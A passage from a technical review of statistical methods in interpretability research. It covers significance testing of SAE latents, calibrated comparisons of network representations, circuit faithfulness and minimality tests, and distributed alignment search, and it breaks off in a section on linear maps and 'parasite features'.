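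Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Suppose one of 600 independent components has a true correlation of 0.25 with the labels and the rest have none. A Bonferroni test on all 300 sentences would detect it about 68% of the time. Choosing the best component on 150 sentences and testing it on the other 150 would succeed only about 37% of the time, mainly because a component with no true correlation often scores highest in the first half. Testing the ten best components on the second half, with a correction for ten tests, reduces this risk. The loss of power hardly matters when text is plentiful. Related passages must stay on the same side of the split. The test data can also be used only once, because going back to it to try another candidate resumes the search.

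In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used a split of this kind on four pairs of a language model and an SAE. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts, applying Benjamini-Hochberg within each of eleven tasks, and used another 1,755 prompts to measure the effects of interventions.

The split kept selection on the same prompts from inflating the latents' measured effects, but association could still be a poor guide to those effects. Guo and colleagues predicted how ablating a latent would change the log-probability of the answer. Predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear probe. The probe probably did worse than chance in part because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that were inactive there.

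In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first for association barely changed this probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Researchers who want latents for steering should select them by estimated effect, then test that effect on new prompts.

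### The best match between two networks

Comparisons between whole networks often also involve a search. Huh and colleagues' 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks represent the world in more similar ways as they improve, even if one was trained on images and another on text. Their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the models' capability. Each score was the highest over all pairs of layers, and larger models usually have more layers to search.

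Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the trend survives a proper null. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. One common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold the two networks' activations for the same inputs, with the mean removed, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

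where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. CKA is a global score because it depends on the similarity of every input to every other. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local score. It finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network and averages the share that the two lists have in common.

CKA and mutual nearest neighbours have very different chance levels. For unrelated noise with d dimensions, n inputs and equal variance in every direction, CKA is roughly (d/n)/(1 + d/n). This rises from 0.16 to 0.89 over the study's range of d/n, which is 0.19 to 8. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers these figures, but wider networks still get higher CKA scores by chance. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

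Gröger and colleagues shuffled which text went with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, and took the highest score over all layer pairs each time. If T is the real maximum and c is the 95% threshold from the shuffles, the calibrated score is

(T − c)/(1 − c)

or zero if T is below c. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 becomes 0.08. In simulations with unrelated networks, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave scores that rose with depth, so the null has to include the final selection.

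Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on their overall geometry.

The evidence for local agreement is stronger than the evidence against global convergence, because correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still well above zero and the study included only about a dozen language models from three families. The study shows that much of the apparent global trend came from width and depth, but a modest real trend may remain.

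*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. This follow-up argues that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. CKA is global rather than local, and it also depends on how similar inputs are, whereas mutual nearest neighbours records only which inputs are related. The paper therefore adds a global measure that compares only which inputs are related. For each model, the measure connects all 1,024 inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest possible network of links, and then counts the links that two models share.

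For their null, You and colleagues chose the best layer pair again in each of 500 shuffles, and they applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the 204 pairs of models. A Bonferroni correction would have needed at least 4,079 shuffles. Every pair of models was significant on both the local measure and the tree, and both scores generally rose with model size. When they also required the lengths of shared links to match, agreement fell at about the same rate on both measures, to under 6% of its original level at a fairly strict setting.

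This supports their distinction between relations and distances. The claim of global convergence is less secure, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so the tree is partly a local measure. This may help explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across model pairs. A stronger test would count only the links that join distant groups of inputs.

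### Knockoffs for SAE latents

The corrections so far test each latent separately. If two latents nearly always fire together and only one is informative about sentiment, both will correlate with sentiment. Model-X knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond all the others, while controlling the false discovery rate. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as a task for statisticians. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) is an early attempt using knockoffs.

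A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but contains no extra information about the labels. Enkhbayar trained one classifier on all the latents and their knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The statistic for latent j is

Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|

If the latent adds nothing, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W ≥ t. The method selects all latents with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

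(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target FDR.

Enkhbayar used layer 3 of Pythia-70M, an SAE with 32,768 latents, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Estimating the correlations among all the latents would have taken far more data, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had equally large negative values.

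The FDR guarantee depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution, which is doubtful here. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the latents' means and estimated covariances. He writes in one place that the method doesn't assume normality, but acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in the abstract. SAE latents are far from normal. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5.2% of inputs and exactly zero on the rest, but its knockoff would almost never be exactly zero. The two are therefore not interchangeable, and W may be biased towards one of them even if the latent is useless.

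Other figures in the paper are also weaker evidence than they appear. The method selects latents for high W, so even the top quarter of pure normal noise would have a mean W about twice the mean absolute W of the rest. The ratio for the selected latents was 5.4, which Enkhbayar presents as a sign of genuine separation. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its training data, and the whole analysis used one random seed, although a new draw of knockoffs could change the selection.

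The result also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of latents are noise. Some may have had effects too small to detect, and two latents that contain the same information can each look unnecessary when the other is present.

Researchers could check the Gaussian approximation by keeping the real latents and generating artificial labels from, say, 50 of them. They would then know which selections were false and could measure the actual false discovery rate over many repetitions. If that rate stayed near 10%, the 129 latents would be much more credible.

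## Testing circuits against alternative circuits

The corrections in the previous section suit candidates that a researcher can score one at a time, but there are too many possible circuits to score them all. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges, which are the connections between its attention heads and MLP layers. If any subset of these edges counts as a circuit, the number of possible circuits has more than 9,600 digits. Researchers instead compare a circuit with a few alternatives, and the strength of the result depends on which alternatives they choose.

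### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. It is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. The whole network is always faithful and complete, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size.

A common score compares how the circuit and the network respond to a change of input. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the example of verb agreement. The clean input, "The book on the table", calls for a singular verb, and the corrupted input, "The books on the table", for a plural one. Let M be the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. Then

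faithfulness = (M_circuit(clean) − M(corrupted)) / (M_network(clean) − M(corrupted))

where the edges outside the circuit keep their activations from the corrupted input. If M rises from −0.7 to 0.8 in the network and from −0.7 to 0.65 in the circuit, faithfulness is 1.35/1.5 = 0.9. An empty circuit scores 0 and the whole network scores 1.

This ratio is unstable when the network barely responds. If M rises by 0.02 in the network and 0.08 in the circuit, faithfulness is 4, although the two increases differ by only 0.06. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme scores on individual inputs to this kind of effect, not to bad circuits.

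Other studies use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the network's and is zero if they are identical.

### How ablation changes the score

Researchers can replace the activations outside a circuit with zeros, with averages, or with activations from another prompt, which is called resampling. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia models, using a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. With resampling, the circuits' mean accuracy was 42% in the smallest model and 88% to 96% in the others. With averages, it ranged from 14% to 68%, and with zeros, it fell to near chance in the three largest models.

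The score also depends on which edges the researcher keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a small core of edges in Pythia-1.4b. Its accuracy was about 12% when they kept only those edges and about 97% when they kept every outgoing edge of the core's components.

The choice of ablation also affects which circuits a search finds. ACDC, a widely used search method, tests edges one at a time and removes those whose ablation hardly changes the output. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on GPT-2 Small with two kinds of ablation and the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges with resample ablation and 2,195 with zero ablation. Faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same ablation and the same rule for keeping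 edges.

### Three strict tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the three ideal properties into significance tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test uses a task score s, such as the log-probability of the right answer.

**Equivalence** tests faithfulness. If a circuit C is as good as the network M, each should beat the other on about half the inputs. The null hypothesis is

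|P(s(C) > s(M)) − 1/2| < ε

With ε = 0.1, a circuit fails if it outscores the network on significantly less than 40% or more than 60% of inputs. The test doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores slightly below the network on every input fails, while one that scores far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the rest passes.

**Independence** tests completeness. Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and run what remains, its complement. If the circuit does all the work, the complement's scores should be unrelated to the network's. They measure the relation with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect curved relations as well as straight ones. For every pair of inputs i and j, Kᵢⱼ is close to 1 if the complement's two scores are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. Lᵢⱼ is the same for the network's scores. After centring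 both tables so that every row and column averages zero,

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

where n is the number of inputs. The value is high if pairs of inputs with similar scores in one list also tend to have similar scores in the other. A permutation test then shuffles the network's scores among the inputs and recomputes HSIC each time. Shi and colleagues divide the number of higher shuffled values by the number of shuffles without adding 1 to each, so their p-values can be exactly zero.

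A complement can be independent of the network and still do the task perfectly. For example, any complement would be independent of a network that had the same score on every input. Researchers should therefore also report the complement's accuracy. In the copying study, it was 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and at most 0.44% for the others.

Testing **minimality** requires a baseline for how much the score changes when an unnecessary edge is removed, because removing any edge changes the score a little. Shi and colleagues create unnecessary edges by adding a random path to the circuit, which gives an inflated circuit. They then remove one of the added edges and measure the average change in score. Repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times gives the reference distribution.

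The null hypothesis is that removing a given edge of the original circuit has a larger effect than removing more than 90% of the added ones. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the edge counts as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges, and a circuit passes if the hypothesis is not rejected for any of its edges. This standard is demanding, since in a circuit with 24 edges and 1,000 added edges, each original edge must matter more than at least about 870 of the added ones for the circuit to pass.

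In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes when the evidence against this is weak. For example, if a circuit beats the network on 6 of 20 inputs, the equivalence test gives p = 0.26 and the circuit passes. If it beats the network on 60 of 200 inputs, also 30%, p is about 0.002 and it fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

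### Which circuits passed

They tested six circuits. Two came from compiled networks, whose correct circuits are known. The other four came from trained models:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley".
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit completes "When Mary and John went out, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
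- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from 1973 to 19" with a number above 73.

| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it beat the network | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Always tied | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Pass (disputed) |
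| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

The compiled circuits are positive controls, and they show that a correct circuit can pass. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models with two and four layers. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small failed every test. Removing about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, or about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness.

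Two of the passes are doubtful. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but its dataset of 40 sequences may have been too small to detect dependence. Its HSIC was 0.001, the same to three decimals as for the docstring and IOI circuits, which failed that test. Shi and colleagues list the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results but write in an appendix that fewer than half its edges had a significant effect.

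### Random circuits are a weak baseline

A circuit that fails a strict test may still be useful, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits, built from random paths between input and output. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the 0.05 level, that it beats at least 90% of all such circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the network's edges, while the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges.

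Bayat Makou and colleagues used an easier comparison. For each of their 75 circuits, they drew 100 random sets with the same number of edges and didn't require the edges to connect. Every circuit beat all 100 sets, which gives the smallest p-value possible with 100 draws, 1/101.

A random set of edges rarely contains a working computation. The circuits in Pythia-1.4b had 2.8% of the model's edges. If copying requires a chain of three particular edges, a random set of that size has about a one in 46,000 chance of containing all three. Other chains may also perform the copying, but each is about as unlikely to be included. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, found that random baselines were similarly weak in GPT-2 Small, where random replacements for circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges scored 0.00 on all seven tasks.

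Even a poor circuit can beat a baseline of random edge sets that score near zero. EAP-IG, a search method that ranks edges by gradients, found circuits in Pythia-410m with an average accuracy of 9%. ACDC's circuits of the same size averaged 96%. Both methods' circuits would probably beat 100 random sets, so this baseline can't distinguish a good circuit from a nearly useless one.

The alternatives below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

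| Alternative | What beating it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges, same number | The choice of edges matters | Most sets contain no working path |
| Random paths, same number of edges | Connected paths alone are not enough | Few paths carry relevant information |
| Random paths, many more edges | The circuit beats much larger ones | A large set may contain the circuit itself |
| The circuit plus a random path | Each edge matters more than an arbitrary addition | The added path may be useful |
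| Plausible rivals of equal size | The circuit is better than serious competitors | The score may rank them wrongly |
| A reference circuit | The circuit improves on an accepted explanation | The reference may be poor |

Researchers can also compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random edges. Shi and colleagues found that, for all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But with resampling, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole network. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

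### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Comparing equal-size circuits only helps if the score distinguishes better circuits from worse ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on 14 tasks. Four used published circuits in pretrained language models, including IOI and greater-than. The other ten used small networks built to contain a known circuit.

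They made alternative circuits by replacing components of each reference circuit with others, from a single component up to 75% of them, which kept the size constant. They scored faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the network, always with resampling. For the greater-than task, they counted correct answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one that scores higher on answers has the worse faithfulness score.

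Faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the four pretrained tasks when both measures used resampling. When the faithfulness score used zeros instead, the rate for the greater-than task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the better-scoring circuit in those misranked pairs was 25.5 points less accurate on average.

Misranking was more common among circuits found by search methods. In the pretrained models, with resampling, the rate was between 13.2% and 24.4% for each of four methods. Two other scores, one based on differences in logits (the raw outputs behind the probabilities) and the other on differences in probabilities, had similar error rates.

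These errors matter less than their frequency suggests. With resampling, the average loss among misranked pairs from the search methods was only 0.9 to 2.0 points. Each of the 100 test prompts had three different replacements, so one point is about three answers, and many of these pairs were nearly tied. Among the edited circuits in the pretrained models, 12% of misrankings lost at least five points with resampling, compared with 65% with zeros.

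Scoring with zeros produced larger errors partly because the measure of answers always used resampling, a different kind of ablation. The networks with known circuits provide better evidence. In one of them, scoring with zeros ranked an edited circuit above the known one in 71.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points, which makes it a poor guide to the mechanism.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, in which ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components and some circuits tolerate the change better than others. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the network's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, this reversed the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

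This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the 96% should be compared with how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking.

A reference circuit should also be checked before it is used as a standard. The published docstring circuit matched the network's answers only 34% of the time, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average.

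### Two pathways and three faithful circuits

Sometimes several circuits have a perfect score, so they can't be ranked. This happens in the small network from the first section, where nodes A and B both copy the input X and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Méloux and colleagues use this network to show which observations can separate the possible circuits. Suppose X is 1 on 30% of inputs and ablation sets a node to 0. Intervening on a node outside a circuit doesn't change that circuit's output. The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit's output differs from the network's.

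| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | A set to 0 | B set to 1 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| B only | 0% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without interventions, three circuits are perfectly faithful. If we choose the smallest, the A-only and B-only circuits tie, and we can't use any other general preference to choose between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

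Intervening on single nodes settles which circuit is correct, because only the circuit with both nodes is right in every column. That circuit had been discarded because of the preference for small circuits. Giving a node the value it would have on another input is called an interchange intervention, and the method also works for larger networks.

A completeness test would also have exposed the problem, because B can still do the whole task after A is removed. Testing edges for minimality one at a time would be misleading, because removing either pathway alone changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. The IOI and greater-than circuits may have failed the minimality test partly for this reason.

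A low p-value can't distinguish the A-only circuit from the B-only circuit either, because both beat any random baseline by the same margin. Without interventions, the correct conclusion is that either pathway is sufficient. Further interventions can only rule out circuits that have been perfectly faithful so far.

### Many circuits in one language model

Chen and colleagues looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 Small by repeating a search with a penalty for reusing edges. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, both circuits ranked the correct name above the incorrect one every time. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either.

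Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. The circuits may also be less independent than they seem. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing. Either the shared edges are important, or the other edges left in the network interfere.

The circuits from twenty runs with the penalty averaged 929 edges but had only 11 in common. Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues banned these three edges, the search found no circuit above 80% for the full task, but it did find good circuits when they split the task into its two word orders. The evidence that many different circuits exist is strong, but the claim that they have no common core is less secure.

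The number of acceptable circuits also falls when they have to reproduce more of the network's behavior, as in the two-pathway example. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name and 34% when they had to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word.

### Variation between runs, samples and prompts

Circuits also vary between samples when the search doesn't penalize overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on three fresh samples of words from each of five groups, four of which each covered a different range of word frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs for the same group. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on the sample used to find it.

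These repeat runs are the right baseline for claims that two kinds of input use different circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, repeat runs within one frequency group had an overlap of only 0.385, so the average overlap of 0.366 between circuits for different groups does not by itself show that the groups use different mechanisms. The gap of 0.019 was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.030), however, so word frequency affects which edges the search keeps.

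Adding the edges found for only one group to the shared core raised accuracy on the other groups by 97% as much as on that group, so the group the edges came from had little effect on what they did. As a positive control, the team trained small networks to use two different rules depending on a cue. The same analysis detected differences in both the edges and their function in these networks, so it could have found separate mechanisms for the groups if the differences had been large enough.

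Changing the wording of a prompt can have a larger effect. Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a single circuit that covers a whole task. The two groups may still share a mechanism, because the copying circuits also differed and still worked on each other's inputs. To show that the mechanisms differ, researchers would need to run each circuit on the other group's prompts.

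Several runs are better than one for finding a circuit that will serve as an explanation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in most runs, accuracy rose by about five points.

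## Testing a learned match between a network and an algorithm

A circuit shows which components matter for a task, but not what they compute. Causal abstraction is a common framework for testing the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm step by step. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables, proposes where each variable is in the activations, and checks whether changing the activations there has the effect the algorithm predicts. The researcher usually has to train a search method to find these locations, and a powerful enough search can produce a match even if the network doesn't carry out the algorithm.

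### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. The task is to output "true" if two inputs, p and q, are both true. The hypothesised algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into a variable V₂, then checks whether both are true. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden neurons:

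H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true", and the network is right on all four possible inputs.

One test of whether H₁ holds V₁ uses a base input in which only q is true and a source input in which both are true. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes V₁ from the source, both variables are true, so it outputs "true". The network's H₁ is 0.60 on the source and its H₂ is 0.94 on the base, so its output after the swap is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. This means "false", so the prediction fails.

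Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Swapping H₁ gives the predicted output for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs, an IIA of 94%, even though the hypothesis is wrong. Leaving the network alone would score 75%, because 12 of the 16 swaps shouldn't change the answer. For the other four, swapping H₁ gives the predicted output three times, and leaving the network alone never does. Researchers should therefore report IIA separately for swaps that should change the answer.

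The hypothesis fails because each neuron mixes p and q. Rotating the two activations by 20 degrees gives coordinates that equal p and q. If we swap the first of these coordinates and rotate back, the output is right for every pair. The network therefore matches the algorithm, but only under the right alignment map, the function that turns activations into coordinates for the algorithm's variables.

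### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and source inputs, swapping one variable gives

h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace. The remaining layers then process h′ as usual. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

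Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on two tasks. In hierarchical equality, the network receives two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesised variables are whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches. In the other task, BERT judges whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, and the variable is whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal".

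IIA was 100% on both tasks, but further analysis showed that the subspace in BERT encoded the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. The equality variables did not decompose into identities like this. So even a perfect IIA may not show what a subspace represents. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also shows that several algorithms can match the same network.

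### With an unrestricted map, everything matches

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to separate the variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
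- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if the weights are exact real numbers. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice.

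In the proof, the map performs the algorithm's computation itself. Every input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input, compute the variable, and store it in one coordinate. The other coordinates preserve the rest of the information about the input. A swap then creates a new combination, such as the variable from one input and everything else from another. The inverse map can send this combination to any activations that make the network give the predicted answer. Infinitely many activations lead to each answer, so every combination can have its own activations, which keeps the map invertible.

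A perfect match of this kind is possible whether or not the network works like the algorithm, so a high IIA from a very flexible map is not evidence that the network does. But the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others.

### Flexible maps on random networks

Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity: single neurons, rotations, and invertible neural networks of various sizes. For the hierarchical equality task, they used a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, IIA fell substantially at the third layer, which suggests that the algorithm's variables are hard to recover there. With the most flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer.

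The flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. That score was the best of five runs, so it somewhat overstates the typical result. Simpler maps, including rotations, did worse on the random networks and improved as the networks learned the task.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, the "Mary and John" task from the circuit tests. The algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names, and swapping its value between sentences with different orders should switch the answer to the other name. On randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, flexible maps reached 100% IIA. In the 410-million-parameter model, the largest map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about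 3,000 steps. Rotations reached nearly perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

The perfect scores on random models depended on the test sentences, though new, sharing names with the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for the two, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still had perfect IIA and the rotation did reasonably well, so testing on new names distinguished the trained model from the random one.

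Another of their experiments shows how easily a map can memorise its training data. One proposed algorithm for hierarchical equality stored the first object. After training on 1,000 swaps, a flexible map had an IIA of over 99% on those swaps. With 1.28 million swaps, its IIA never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. IIA on the training data is therefore nearly meaningless unless the dataset is much too large to memorise.

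The null baseline also needs enough training. For the random 31-million-parameter model, the map's training error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 steps would have concluded that the random network could not match the algorithm, and would have overstated the difference between it and the trained network.

### A match that survived randomisation

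*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post, applied the random-network test to BERT's sentence-implication task. A result from the original DAS study motivated the test. According to the post, Geiger and colleagues had found IIA near chance on small random networks for hierarchical equality, but it rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. Even a rotation can therefore produce a partial match if it has enough dimensions to search.

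The algorithm for the BERT task has two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether one of the differing words implies the other. A negation reverses the answer. In the replication, DAS searched for 256-dimensional subspaces at layer 9, which has 768 dimensions. IIA on the trained network was 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952 across three random seeds. On a BERT with random weights it was 0.393, and smaller subspaces scored slightly lower.

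The post also randomised the trained network in stages, from the output down, and ran DAS again at each stage.

| Randomised parts | Task score (F1) | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Final classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
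| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

Two further checks kept the trained network but changed the target. IIA was 0.507 with shuffled answers for the swaps and 0.503 with two random variables in place of the real ones. The training error also stayed high in both cases, so the rotation couldn't memorise the wrong targets. This failure was not guaranteed, because a single 256-dimensional subspace of 768 dimensions has 131,072 free parameters and there were only 24,000 training examples.

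These results are good evidence that the high IIA depends on what BERT learned, but the random network may have been an easy baseline. The post takes 0.5 as chance, which makes scores of 0.33 to 0.39 look worse than guessing, but the IIA figures are probably F1 scores averaged over the two answers. A network that always gives the same answer gets 0.5 for accuracy but 0.333 for averaged F1, and 0.333 is also the task score in most rows of the table. If the random BERT gives one answer to everything, a swap between two ordinary inputs may be unable to change that answer, wherever the variables are. A random network with a trained final classifier would be a harder baseline.

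In the middle rows of the table, randomising layer 11 left the network unable to do the task at all, but DAS still reached an IIA of 0.68. The lower layers still held the relevant information, and the rotation seems to have routed it to the output. Sutter and colleagues likewise found that rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy. When this happens, the map is probably doing part of the task itself.

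The post acknowledges that its tests covered only obviously wrong algorithms. A harder test would use a plausible alternative, such as one that stores the identities of the two words instead of the relation between them.

### How much freedom should the map have?

The theorem resembles an older problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if "implementing" a computation is defined loosely, the claim that a physical system implements one becomes trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond by making implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. On this view, the claim that a network implements an algorithm must specify the permitted maps, such as rotations, to be definite enough to be false. They argue that the choice of class should depend on what we want from an explanation, and they emphasise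 generalisation and prediction.

This avoids the trivial result, but researchers must then decide which maps to permit. Restricting the search to rotations assumes that the network stores its variables in linear subspaces, so a rotation will miss a variable stored non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store some information that way. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

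One partial answer is to report IIA for a range of maps, from single neurons to large non-linear ones, on both the trained network and several random copies. The difference between the trained and random curves is more informative than either alone. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, only larger non-linear maps reached perfect IIA early in training, but small ones did later. Researchers can also use the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes, which Arora and colleagues (2024) have applied to causal abstraction.

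### When a linear map creates the connection

Restricting the map to linear functions does not entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with one extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject as −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer makes the next verb "are" when its value is positive and "is" when its value is negative.

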